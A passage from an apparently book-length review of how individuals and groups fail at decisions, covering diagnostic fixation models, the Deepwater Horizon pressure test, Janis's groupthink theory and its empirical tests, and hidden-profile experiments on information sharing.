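N can never be lower than P, so contrary evidence can slow the growth of her belief but not reduce it. Even if every test contradicts her diagnosis, she stays exactly as sure as she was. At 25 minutes she is 0.93 sure of the wrong diagnosis, and the alternative has reached 0.84. The alternative would overtake it after about 50 minutes if the simulation continued, but a patient who is short of oxygen doesn't have that long. For any E below 1, contrary evidence would eventually lower her belief, though that could also take too long to save the patient.

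The vagabonding doctor is the most open of the three to evidence. She drops each wrong diagnosis in about two and a half minutes and reaches the right one in half the time the adaptive doctor needs, but she abandons it four and a half minutes later. By then she has completed 44% of its steps. Her confidence in it is 0.64, and the next alternative has become just as plausible. At the same stage, the adaptive doctor's confidence in the right diagnosis is 0.86, and the plausibility of her alternative is only 0.42.

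### Why some self-confirmation helps

In this model, a doctor can drop the right diagnosis because evidence for it arrives slowly, while alternatives seem more plausible the longer the patient remains in trouble. She has to keep a diagnosis long enough to find out whether it is right. Some unearned confidence gives her that time, by raising her belief directly and by making her think less about alternatives. Morrison and colleagues call this period the diagnosis's honeymoon.

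Working faster can also keep a doctor from rejecting the right diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues ran the vagabonding case eleven times, varying the time needed for each step from 1 to 16 minutes. The doctor settled on the right diagnosis in the faster runs and rejected it in the slower ones. The weaker her self-confirmation, the faster she has to act to settle on it. By this reasoning, vagabonding should be most likely when test results are slow, the stakes are high and there are many plausible explanations. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation could push them into vagabonding.

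The benefit of bias depends on the debatable assumption that an untested alternative becomes more attractive just because the problem continues. A perfectly rational doctor would not need to be overconfident, since she would not give up a half-tested diagnosis for one she hadn't tested at all. Morrison and colleagues rejected a perfectly rational model as unrealistic, and the behavior of the 17 vagabonding doctors suggests they had good reason to. But if self-confirmation helps by keeping people from abandoning half-tested diagnoses, a checklist that made them finish their tests might do the same.

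The model shows that one mechanism could produce both failures, but not that it did. Morrison and colleagues designed it to reproduce the behaviour of the same 39 doctors. They acknowledge that it can also produce fixation without any increase in bias if new ideas come too slowly, and that there is too little data to choose between such explanations. They also made the evidence in the model unusually reliable, since further testing always counts against a wrong diagnosis and in favour of a right one.

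### When someone else supplies the diagnosis

The doctors in the model form their own first impression, but in a hospital that impression often comes from a colleague. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this matters. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with a patient simulator, researchers gave some participants a wrong diagnosis in advance and concluded that such diagnoses easily lead to fixation. Misled participants who overcame the wrong diagnosis were similar in experience, knowledge and personality to those who didn't. The researchers attributed the difference to circumstances, such as whether someone happened to ask a few specific questions.

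*The impact of the framing effect on performance* also randomised doctors in a simulated anaesthetic emergency, giving some of them a handover worded to mislead, but found no such effect. Both groups took about equally long to reach the correct diagnosis. The two results are compatible if a misleading emphasis does less harm than naming a wrong diagnosis outright, but neither study made that comparison.

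### What a group adds

Rudolph studied how individual doctors solved the problem. A group should have advantages, because its members can remember more, watch more things at once and think of more explanations. *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision making process* (Kämmer, 2023) cites studies in which pairs and larger groups did better than individuals at diagnosis, but it also lists biased searches for information among the risks of working together.

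In one simulation, groups of physicians made mistakes that a doctor working alone could not have made. *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory* (Tschan, Semmer and colleagues, 2009) describes how 20 groups handled an emergency patient, some of whose symptoms pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the correct diagnosis without help, eight found it with help and six missed it.

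The wrong diagnosis implied that the patient's two lungs should sound different. They sounded the same, but some of the physicians heard a difference. These physicians perceived supporting evidence that wasn't there, whereas a confident doctor in the model only gives less weight to contrary evidence. In a group, the mistake can also spread. If a physician announces that one lung is quieter, a colleague who hasn't listened will take this as a clinical finding and has no way to know that the diagnosis led the physician to hear it.

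The second problem was that physicians often read the patient's chart, which contained pivotal information, without mentioning that information to the others. The rest of the group could reasonably assume that a colleague who had just read the chart would have reported anything important, so they took the colleague's silence to mean that it held nothing useful. Tschan and colleagues call this illusory transactive memory. Transactive memory is a group's system for dividing up knowledge, in which each member relies on the others to know certain things. The silence was worse than an ordinary failure to share facts, because the group now believed that it had ruled something out.

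Tschan and colleagues expected groups to do better if they considered more information, reasoned explicitly, and "talked to the room", which means thinking aloud for everyone present. The results supported only the predictions about explicit reasoning and talking to the room. A physician who explains why she suspects something gives her colleagues a chance to notice a gap in her reasoning, whereas a longer list of findings may not. But nobody assigned groups to reason aloud, so the groups that did may have had better diagnosticians. The study also had no physicians working alone, so it can't show whether the groups did better or worse than their members would have separately.

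### The failed pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were preparing to temporarily leave an oil well called Macondo. They had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. The weight of the drilling mud in the well also held the oil and gas back, and they were about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. First they had to check the cement with a negative pressure test, in which the crew release the pressure inside the well and watch what happens. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out.

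The cement in the Macondo well had failed, but the crew tested it over several hours, decided that it had passed and began to remove the mud. The blowout that followed killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

The chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives the most detailed account of the test. The drill pipe ran from the rig down into the well, and the kill line, a narrower pipe, connected the rig to the top of the well. The chief counsel compares them to two straws in the same glass of water, because both should have shown the same pressure, measured in pounds per square inch (psi).

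| Time | What the crew did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 4:58 p.m. | Released pressure from the drill pipe, but could not get below 260 psi | Drill pipe rose to 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 p.m. | Released the drill pipe to 0 psi | Drill pipe rose to 773 psi |
| 5:53 p.m. | Released the drill pipe to 0 psi through the kill line | Drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi |
| From 6:40 p.m. | Released the kill line to 0 psi and watched it for 30 minutes | Kill line stayed at 0 psi; drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi |

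Soon after the first reading, the crew noticed that the fluid level was dropping in the riser, the wide pipe between the well and the rig. They concluded that fluid was leaking past a rubber seal around the drill pipe. They tightened the seal and topped up the riser, and the level held. The leak was real and could have explained what they had seen so far. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found no testimony that anyone had considered the other possibility, that the well itself was no longer sealed. Once the crew had fixed the leak, it could no longer explain why the pressure kept coming back.

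The men in charge were concerned by the 1,400 psi reading. BP operated the well, and its two well site leaders discussed the reading with the drilling crew, who worked for the contractor Transocean. According to BP's witnesses, the toolpusher, who supervised the crew, blamed a "bladder effect". He said the heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the rubber seal, which passed the pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. He said this "happens all the time", and the driller said he had seen it too. A trainee asked about it and accepted the answer.

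Every industry expert the chief counsel's team consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have eliminated it, and the crew had already done that three times. The crew therefore had the evidence to reject the theory before anyone proposed it.

One of the well site leaders was apparently still uneasy and insisted on a second test, on the kill line. The line passed, but that may have been because it was blocked, perhaps by the thick fluid that the crew had pumped in to separate the mud from the seawater. BP had made this fluid from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, largely to avoid the cost of disposing of it as hazardous waste. The pressure readings on the drill pipe and the kill line now differed by 1,400 psi. The well site leader kept talking about the drill pipe for so long that the crew found it funny, he later said. The group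 accepted the reading that fitted what they believed and attributed the other to the bladder effect.

In Morrison and colleagues' model, more testing always weakens a wrong diagnosis, but at Macondo it produced false reassurance. The crew would have found it harder to accept the result if they had written down beforehand what a failure would look like. Nobody had calculated what to expect. The second release let out 15 barrels of fluid, when a calculation would have predicted three to five. The written procedures did not say what counted as a pass, and one well site leader admitted that nobody had discussed what to do if the test failed.

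The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the decision to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and use evidence that supports what people already believe. The men had many reasons to expect success. The well had passed a different pressure test earlier that day, and others had declared the cement job a success. The crew had lost and regained control of this well several times. One of the well site leaders recalled taking part in about 50 negative pressure tests and had never known one to fail. In the model's terms, the men's belief in the cement was well above 0.5 before the test began.

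The toolpusher's reputation added to this, as his appraisals described him as a leader who consistently made good decisions. One of the well site leaders later reasoned that if the toolpusher had seen the effect so many times, it must be real. The driller's agreement looked like independent confirmation, but both men may have learned the same mistaken explanation for the same harmless readings on earlier wells, in which case his agreement added no evidence.

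The group could have asked BP's engineers on shore, who had expertise in such tests. The rig had called them about another problem only the day before, but as far as the chief counsel could establish, nobody called them about the pressure. Shortly before 9 p.m. an engineer in Houston happened to telephone, with the well's data on his screen. One of the well site leaders told him that they had had problems with the test but had resolved them. Like the physician's silence about the chart, this answer implied to a colleague that there was nothing left to check.

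Ignorance may explain some of what happened better than fixation does. Neither company had a standard procedure for the test, and Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret one. Someone who sincerely believed in the bladder effect would not have seen the 1,400 psi reading as evidence of a problem with the cement. But the crew had been trained to recognise oil and gas entering a well during drilling, and the chief counsel points out that the signs are the same during the test. The case for fixation is strongest for the well site leader who kept returning to the reading, because he evidently knew that something was unexplained.

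Nobody can establish exactly what each man believed. The Transocean men most closely involved died in the explosion, and both well site leaders declined to speak to the commission's investigators. The account of the bladder effect comes from notes of BP's interviews with the two leaders and from the trainee's testimony, which Transocean has challenged. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that it remains in dispute whether everyone accepted the theory. Some may have kept their doubts to themselves, and the chief counsel took the length of the discussion as a sign that the men wanted consensus. At least one of them seems to have sincerely believed the theory, since he was still defending it and describing the test results as "rock solid" a week after the blowout.

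## Groupthink: the theory and its tests

The chief counsel suspected that the men on the Deepwater Horizon talked about the pressure test for so long because they wanted to agree. Irving Janis based his theory of groupthink on the same desire to agree. He introduced the theory in a magazine article in 1971 and developed it in books in 1972 and 1982. He chose the name because it sounded like George Orwell's "doublethink". Groupthink became one of the most famous theories in psychology, but many of its predictions have failed in experiments.

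### Janis's chain of causes

Janis thought groupthink occurs in close-knit groups when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". He and his colleague Leon Mann explained the psychology behind it in 1977. A decision with high stakes and no good option is stressful, and people can reduce the stress by avoiding thinking carefully about the decision. They skim the alternatives, misread warnings and find reasons to believe that things will turn out well. In a close group, members can do this together by reassuring one another.

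Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the theory as a chain in which each stage leads to the next.

| Stage | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Cohesion, which he considered necessary but not sufficient |
| | Faults in how the group is organised: insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, no methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs |
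| | A stressful situation: an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and low self-esteem after failures, difficulties or moral dilemmas |
| Tendency | Members seek agreement |
| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability, belief in the group's own morality, shared rationalisation of warnings, stereotypes of opponents, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" |
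| Defects | Too few alternatives, too few objectives, no second look at the preferred option or at rejected ones, a poor search for information, bias in using it, and no contingency plan |
| Outcome | A low chance of success |

Mindguards are members who take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group.

Janis extended the chain as he studied more cases. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), the 1972 version had only four conditions: cohesion, insulation, biased leadership and a lack of procedure. Janis added similar beliefs and stress after studying the Watergate cover-up, which he also considered his best example of groupthink. Because he used Watergate to develop the theory, it can illustrate the theory but can't test it, which would take new cases or experiments.

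### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Janis's *Groupthink* begins with the question President Kennedy asked afterwards: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis ruled out stupidity, because Kennedy's advisers were among the most talented people ever to serve in an American government.

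Janis blamed the failure of the Bay of Pigs landing on the way Kennedy and his advisers had worked together. The planners assumed, for example, that exiles who failed to hold the beach could escape to the Escambray Mountains, about 80 miles away across swamps. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the landing in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside and told him that the president had made up his mind. Janis called Schlesinger's silence self-censorship and Robert Kennedy a mindguard.

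Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and his advisers considered several responses and settled on a naval blockade. Because many of the advisers were the same, he credited the better result to changes in how the group worked.

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, summarises a 1998 study in which Kramer reviewed documents on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam that had been declassified since Janis wrote. Kramer found signs of political calculation, but not necessarily of groupthink. Kennedy had inherited the Bay of Pigs plan from the Eisenhower administration and had campaigned on a hard line against Castro, so cancelling the landing would have exposed him to political attack at home. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another explanation, a "runaway norm" that escalated among both Kennedy's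 and Nixon's advisers.

Schlesinger's silence fits more than one of these accounts. An adviser may hold back because he values the group's harmony, or because he sees that the president has political reasons to go ahead and that arguing is pointless. Only the first is groupthink as Janis defined it, and the minutes would look the same in both cases.

### What the experiments found

Most researchers tested the theory on groups of three to six students. They gave each group 20 to 40 minutes to solve a made-up problem and varied one or two of Janis's conditions.

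In 1977, Flowers asked 40 groups to act as the administrators of a school with money problems, an ageing teacher who could no longer cope and a possible strike. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders either to welcome all views or to press for their own. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Friendship made no difference, and Flowers suggested that removing cohesion might improve Janis's theory.

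Leana's 1985 experiment contradicted Janis more strongly on cohesion. She gave 52 groups 20 minutes to decide which employees a company should lay off. Some groups had worked together in class for 15 weeks, and the others were strangers. Each member had some facts that nobody else in the group had, so Leana could count how many never came up. The strangers shared fewer of these facts than the classmates, perhaps because people who know each other find it easier to speak up. As Janis predicted, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's choice, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did.

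Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, tried to combine cohesion with poor procedure. They told some of 32 groups that their members were well matched and others that they weren't, and instructed some to consider all the alternatives fully. One task was to rank items from a burning ship by their usefulness for survival. The researchers initially found no significant effects. They then re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they were. Moderately cohesive groups now made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without the instructions tended to make the worst ones and disagreed the least.

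These results fit Janis's theory well, but they are much weaker evidence than the original design would have provided. Regrouping the teams by their own ratings undid the random assignment, so some other difference between the teams could explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared on the survival task but not on the other task, a puzzle about horse trading. Callaway and Esser thought the puzzle might be unsuitable because its correct answer is immediately obvious.

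*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to show that conditions imposed by a researcher led to a worse decision. The researchers gave 60 three-person groups a problem about a factory team whose output had dropped because work kept piling up at the station of an ageing worker named Joe. Two people scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers scored 1 because none were available, removing Joe scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

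To create cohesion, the researchers gave some groups a shared name, such as Barracuda, and asked them to list what they had in common. Other groups had no name and listed their differences. To create a threat, the researchers filmed some groups and told them that tapes of badly functioning groups would be shown in classes and company training. The average scores were as follows.

| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
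|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Cohesion and threat each seemed to help on their own but to do harm when combined. Only the differences between 3.87 and the two lowest scores were statistically significant. Groups with neither condition did as badly as those with both, so a poor decision was not evidence of groupthink.

In another experiment, with 41 cohesive groups, the average score was again lower under threat, at 2.17 compared with 3.66. But some threatened groups heard background music that the researchers said would probably hurt their performance. These groups averaged 3.68, about the same as the unthreatened groups. The music itself had made no difference in a trial run. Turner and colleagues concluded that a threatened group tries to protect its good opinion of itself, and that an excuse for failure frees members to concentrate on the problem.

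This is the best laboratory evidence for groupthink, but it supports the link between Janis's conditions and poor decisions better than it supports the symptoms that are supposed to connect them. Members of cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising objections, though the theory predicts they would be less comfortable. Groups under both conditions did not report considering fewer alternatives or remember fewer facts. Turner and colleagues point out that members may have been unable to see their own groupthink or unwilling to admit it. That would explain why the questionnaires missed the symptoms, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

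In 2000, Park tried to test the whole chain with 64 groups of four students playing roles in a 50-minute exercise. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that the results supported two of Park's 23 predictions and that seven were significantly the opposite of what Janis's theory implied. At the usual threshold, about one of 23 tests would be significant by chance, so two successes are weak support, but seven reversals are harder to attribute to chance. Still, these were newly formed groups whose decisions had no real consequences, whereas Janis was writing about presidents and their advisers.

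### Comparing real decisions

Other researchers still studied historical decisions but replaced Janis's narratives with more systematic methods. Tetlock and colleagues made the most ambitious comparison in 1992, using Janis's seven main cases and three others he had suggested. They described how each group worked by sorting a standard set of statements by how well they fitted the group. Then they compared each description with the pattern that groupthink should produce and with several other patterns, including careful decision-making.

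The researchers agreed with Janis on all seven cases. They also classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the pattern, which suggests that the method doesn't label every failure as groupthink. But the researchers relied on books and articles whose authors knew how each decision had turned out. If those authors had read Janis, they may have described the groups in his terms.

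Tetlock and colleagues also tested the links in the theory's causal chain. Faults in a group's organisation and procedures strongly predicted that members would seek agreement. Seeking agreement predicted the symptoms of groupthink, and those symptoms predicted defects in decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to seeking agreement.

McCauley's comparison of eight decisions (1989) shows why cohesion and stress are hard to assess this way. All eight groups were cohesive and under threat, including the two that decided well, so neither condition could explain the difference. The other six conditions varied. Aldag and Fuller counted them as present in 21 of 36 possible instances (58%) across the six groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42%) across the other two. Without Watergate, the first figure drops to 50%. A difference that small in so few cases gives the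 theory little support.

Two larger studies tested whether bad procedure leads to bad results. In 1987, Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for the seven defects. Crises with more defects turned out worse for American interests and increased international conflict more. In 2002, Schafer and Crichlow compared 33 foreign policy decisions, and Rose reports that they confirmed the importance of faults in a group's organisation. These results don't distinguish groupthink from other causes of bad procedure. A group that is tired, rushed or short of information will also consider too few options, and almost any theory of decision-making would predict that it will do worse.

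Esser's review covers 11 laboratory studies and the case research up to 1998. The table compares the two kinds of evidence for each condition.

| Condition | Laboratory studies | Case comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Directive leadership | Four supported Janis; one was mixed | Among the best predictors in McCauley's comparison |
| No methodical procedure | Three supported Janis; one found no effect | Strong link when Tetlock and colleagues combined it with other faults |
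| Insulation | One study, with mixed results | Among the best predictors in McCauley's comparison |
| Similar members | None | Among the best predictors in McCauley's comparison |
| Cohesion | Two found no effect, one found the opposite, four were weak or mixed | Did not predict groupthink |
| Stress | Worse decisions when Turner and colleagues combined it with cohesion | Did not predict groupthink |

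Leadership has the best support, but part of the finding is close to true by definition. If a researcher trains a leader to press for one solution, it isn't surprising that the group discusses fewer others, and Aldag and Fuller object that the cause and the effect overlap. It matters more whether the group then makes worse decisions, and Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, found no sign of that in the leadership experiments. The evidence on procedure is also weaker than its three supporting studies suggest. One is Callaway and Esser's reanalysis, and another found less disagreement but no effect on the quality of the solutions. The third, which wasn't designed to test groupthink, found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

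Cohesion has the least support, although Janis considered it essential. Esser cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, which covered nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. The data did suggest that cohesion might do harm in large groups whose members are held together by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task. The usual view that close teams fail because they are close is therefore mostly wrong, though it may be true of some groups built on friendship.

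### Do the symptoms belong together?

Janis presented groupthink as a syndrome. If he was right, groups with one symptom should tend to have the others. Aldag and Fuller argue that nobody has shown this. In Turner and colleagues' two main experiments, for example, members' confidence in their solution, the measure of invulnerability, correlated with a belief that everyone agreed (0.58 and 0.49) but hardly at all with self-censorship (−0.13 and 0.03). Members may well have been confident because others agreed with them, without anyone suppressing doubts.

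Poor questionnaires may be partly to blame. One commercial questionnaire has five questions for each symptom, and the answers to those five should agree with one another. Esser reports reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.46 for the questionnaire's eight scales, where 1 would be perfect. Measures this unreliable could miss a real syndrome, but they also can't establish one, so inquiries that tick off eight symptoms are relying on a list that nobody has properly validated.

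It is also unclear how many symptoms a group must show to count as a case of groupthink. In 1982, Janis wrote that the damage could follow even if some symptoms were absent, provided others were pronounced enough. In 1989, he wrote that investigators must find practically all of them, along with the conditions and the defects. Almost no experiment has met the 1989 standard, but the 1982 standard is loose enough that a critic can find groupthink in nearly any meeting that went wrong.

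### Starting from the failures

Most of the case studies began with a disaster and looked for groupthink in its history. This is a poor way to find out what causes disasters, because successful groups may behave in the same way. Suppose that 90% of groups that fail show self-censorship, but so do 80% of groups that succeed. If half of all groups fail, finding self-censorship in a group raises the chance that it failed from 50% to only 53%.

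Aldag and Fuller also cite evidence that people who learn that a group did badly will infer that it worked badly. Research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, shows how easily this can happen. In 1989, Esser and Lindoerfer found twice as many statements indicating groupthink as indicating its absence in the official accident report. The proportion indicating groupthink rose in the last 24 hours before launch. But they had no successful launch for comparison, and people normally move towards agreement when they are about to make a decision.

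Janis did include two successes among his cases, so the criticism applies less to him than to many of his followers. Aldag reports that people have blamed groupthink for the Salem witch trials, Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal and Brexit. He distinguishes several meanings the word has acquired, one of which is any group process that comes before a bad result. Used that way, the term can't explain why a group failed, because every group failure would be groupthink by definition.

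### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the theory can reply that the experiments never tested it. Janis wrote about powerful people under extreme stress who cared about belonging to their group, whereas a student who has just met the other two members has little to lose by disagreeing. Esser concluded in 1998 that it was too early to accept or abandon the theory. He also noted that some symptoms can't appear in every setting, since a group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype. These are fair reasons to think the theory could be true, but they aren't evidence that it is. If experiments can't reproduce the conditions Janis described, the evidence has to come from historical cases, which have problems of selection and hindsight.

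In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), Baron conceded that research had failed to support the theory's more ambitious predictions, but thought Janis had described the behaviour correctly. He proposed a "ubiquity model", in which groups of all kinds suppress dissent, drift towards more extreme positions and think too well of themselves. This can happen without a crisis or a close-knit inner circle, as long as members identify with the group, see what it considers normal, and lack confidence in their own judgement.

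Baron's argument accounts for many of the failed experiments. If ordinary groups already show the symptoms, adding cohesion or a directive leader may not increase them much, and the comparison groups will look nearly as bad. But his argument weakens the case studies, because investigators learn less from finding self-censorship and overconfidence in a failed group if these symptoms are common. It also doesn't answer Janis's original question of why Kennedy's advisers did so badly in 1961 and so well the following year.

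### The estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The U.S. Senate's intelligence committee blamed "group think" in its 2004 report on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. It said analysts and their managers shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, so they treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence. The committee listed four signs of groupthink: examining few alternatives, gathering information selectively, pressure to conform, and collective rationalisation. It also criticised managers for not using the agencies' own methods of challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocacy.

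These signs match only two of Janis's eight symptoms and two of his defects, well short of what he required in 1989. His conditions fit even less well. The people who worked on the estimate came from several agencies, some of them rivals, rather than a small group whose members depended on one another for support. There was no illusion of unanimity either, since the estimate included written dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and specialists at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were meant for enriching uranium.

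The political scientist Robert Jervis rejected the committee's explanation in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He argued that the analysts' inferences were wrong but reasonable, and more plausible at the time than the alternatives. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had hidden much of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and had obstructed United Nations inspectors. If Saddam Hussein had nothing left to hide, it was hard to see why he would endure years of sanctions instead of proving it. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held similar beliefs, although their analysts had not taken part in the American meetings.

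Jervis considered overconfidence the serious error. Analysts did not realise how much their conclusion depended on what seemed plausible and how little on recent, direct evidence. When they failed to find weapons, they took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. He thought better analysis would have made the estimate much less certain, but would probably not have led the agencies to conclude that Iraq had no such weapons.

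Jervis has the better explanation of why so many people agreed. If pressure within American agencies had produced the belief, foreign analysts should have been more sceptical, though this comparison isn't decisive because allied services shared some of their information. The committee was still right about much of the behaviour, and its complaint about ambiguous evidence is compatible with what Jervis says about confidence. The estimate is a better example of a shared but inaccurate mental model than of groupthink, because analysts started from the same history and assumptions and treated even missing evidence as support. A reform aimed at social pressure would not have given them a better explanation of Saddam Hussein's behaviour.

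### What is still usable

Aldag's 2022 review is hardly more favourable to the theory than the one he wrote with Fuller in 1993. He finds that researchers have mostly stopped testing it, perhaps because supporting results would seem obvious and contrary ones would meet resistance. But he thinks Janis's practical advice can help a group in a very stressful situation, especially if the group is new, since members of an established group may already have learned how to challenge each other. Rose lists nine of Janis's recommendations and complains that few researchers have tested whether they prevent groupthink. Janis recommends, for example, that leaders hold back their preferences at first and that members discuss the issue with trusted outsiders.

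The advice to leaders has the most evidence behind it, because groups whose leaders announce a preference early discuss fewer options. An inquiry can check for this without using the word groupthink, by establishing when the leader first stated a view, which alternatives the group had discussed by then, and whether anyone raised a new one afterwards. It should ask the same questions about similar decisions that went well.

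McCauley also distinguished sincere agreement from agreement only in public, which Janis had largely overlooked. He found evidence of private disagreement in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. In the other four, members seem to have agreed sincerely, so a leader who invited objections might have heard none. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, Kennedy's advisers did have objections, and Schlesinger had put his in writing.

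## How facts and doubts fail to reach the group

Schlesinger and his colleagues worked closely together, but objections can also go unheard among people who barely know each other. One member may know a fact that the others need, keep quiet about a doubt, or have a reason to ignore bad news. Several people may also reach the same wrong answer separately because they started from the same assumption, which makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

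### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a decision task in which group members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Suppose three engineers have to decide whether a failed cooling system or a cyberattack is slowing down a data centre. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven point to the cooling system and four to an attack, but the engineers don't all know the same ones.

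| | Facts pointing to the cooling | Facts pointing to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second engineer | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Third engineer | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each engineer knows four facts that point to an attack and three that point to the cooling, so all three would vote for an attack, which is the wrong answer. If each mentioned just one fact that the other two didn't know, all three would know five facts that point to the cooling and four that point to an attack.

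The data centre is invented, but the way the facts are divided among the engineers follows *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which gives two reasons why discussion often fails to correct the error. First, a fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up. If each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average they would mention 2.6 of the four facts about an attack and 2.5 of the seven about the cooling, so the evidence would sound evenly balanced. Second, people tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already believe, and all three engineers believe in the attack.

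Stasser and Titus tested this by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. In a third set of groups, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C, so that they would disagree. Every group had all the facts between its members, and the researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information.

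| | Everyone had all the facts | Partial facts favoured B | Partial facts favoured B for some and C for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before the discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

In the groups whose facts favoured B, discussion raised support for B from 61% to 75% of members. Afterwards, members remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but no more of its bad points.

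Disagreement did not help the groups as Stasser and Titus had expected. Supporters of B and C could argue at length without anyone making the case for A, the right answer. Seven groups with partial facts did choose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. Disagreement seems to have helped only when someone already favored A.

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. They found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If that figure compares odds, as meta-analyses often do, groups that would succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed about 33% of the time with a hidden profile, or 10% if it compares probabilities.

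Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* that the meta-analysis also found that the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how many of their private facts members mentioned, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on those facts. Mentioning a fact at all therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it.

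Even a full exchange of facts may not lead people to the best option. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Hardly any of them identified the best candidate, apparently because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. Hearing others' preferences can make this worse. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups found the best option when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

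Lack of effort does not explain these failures well. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes repeated the classic experiment but paid people for choosing the best candidate, and groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. The problem does not require a close-knit group either. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to combine their opinions. In Leana's study, classmates likewise shared more of their private facts than strangers did.

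These experiments deliberately create a worst case, in which the facts mislead nearly everyone in the same direction. They don't show how often that happens outside the laboratory. They also compare groups with better-informed groups, not with individuals. Among the students whose facts favoured B, 25% preferred A before the discussion and 24% of groups chose A, so talking made almost no difference.

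### Doubts that people keep to themselves

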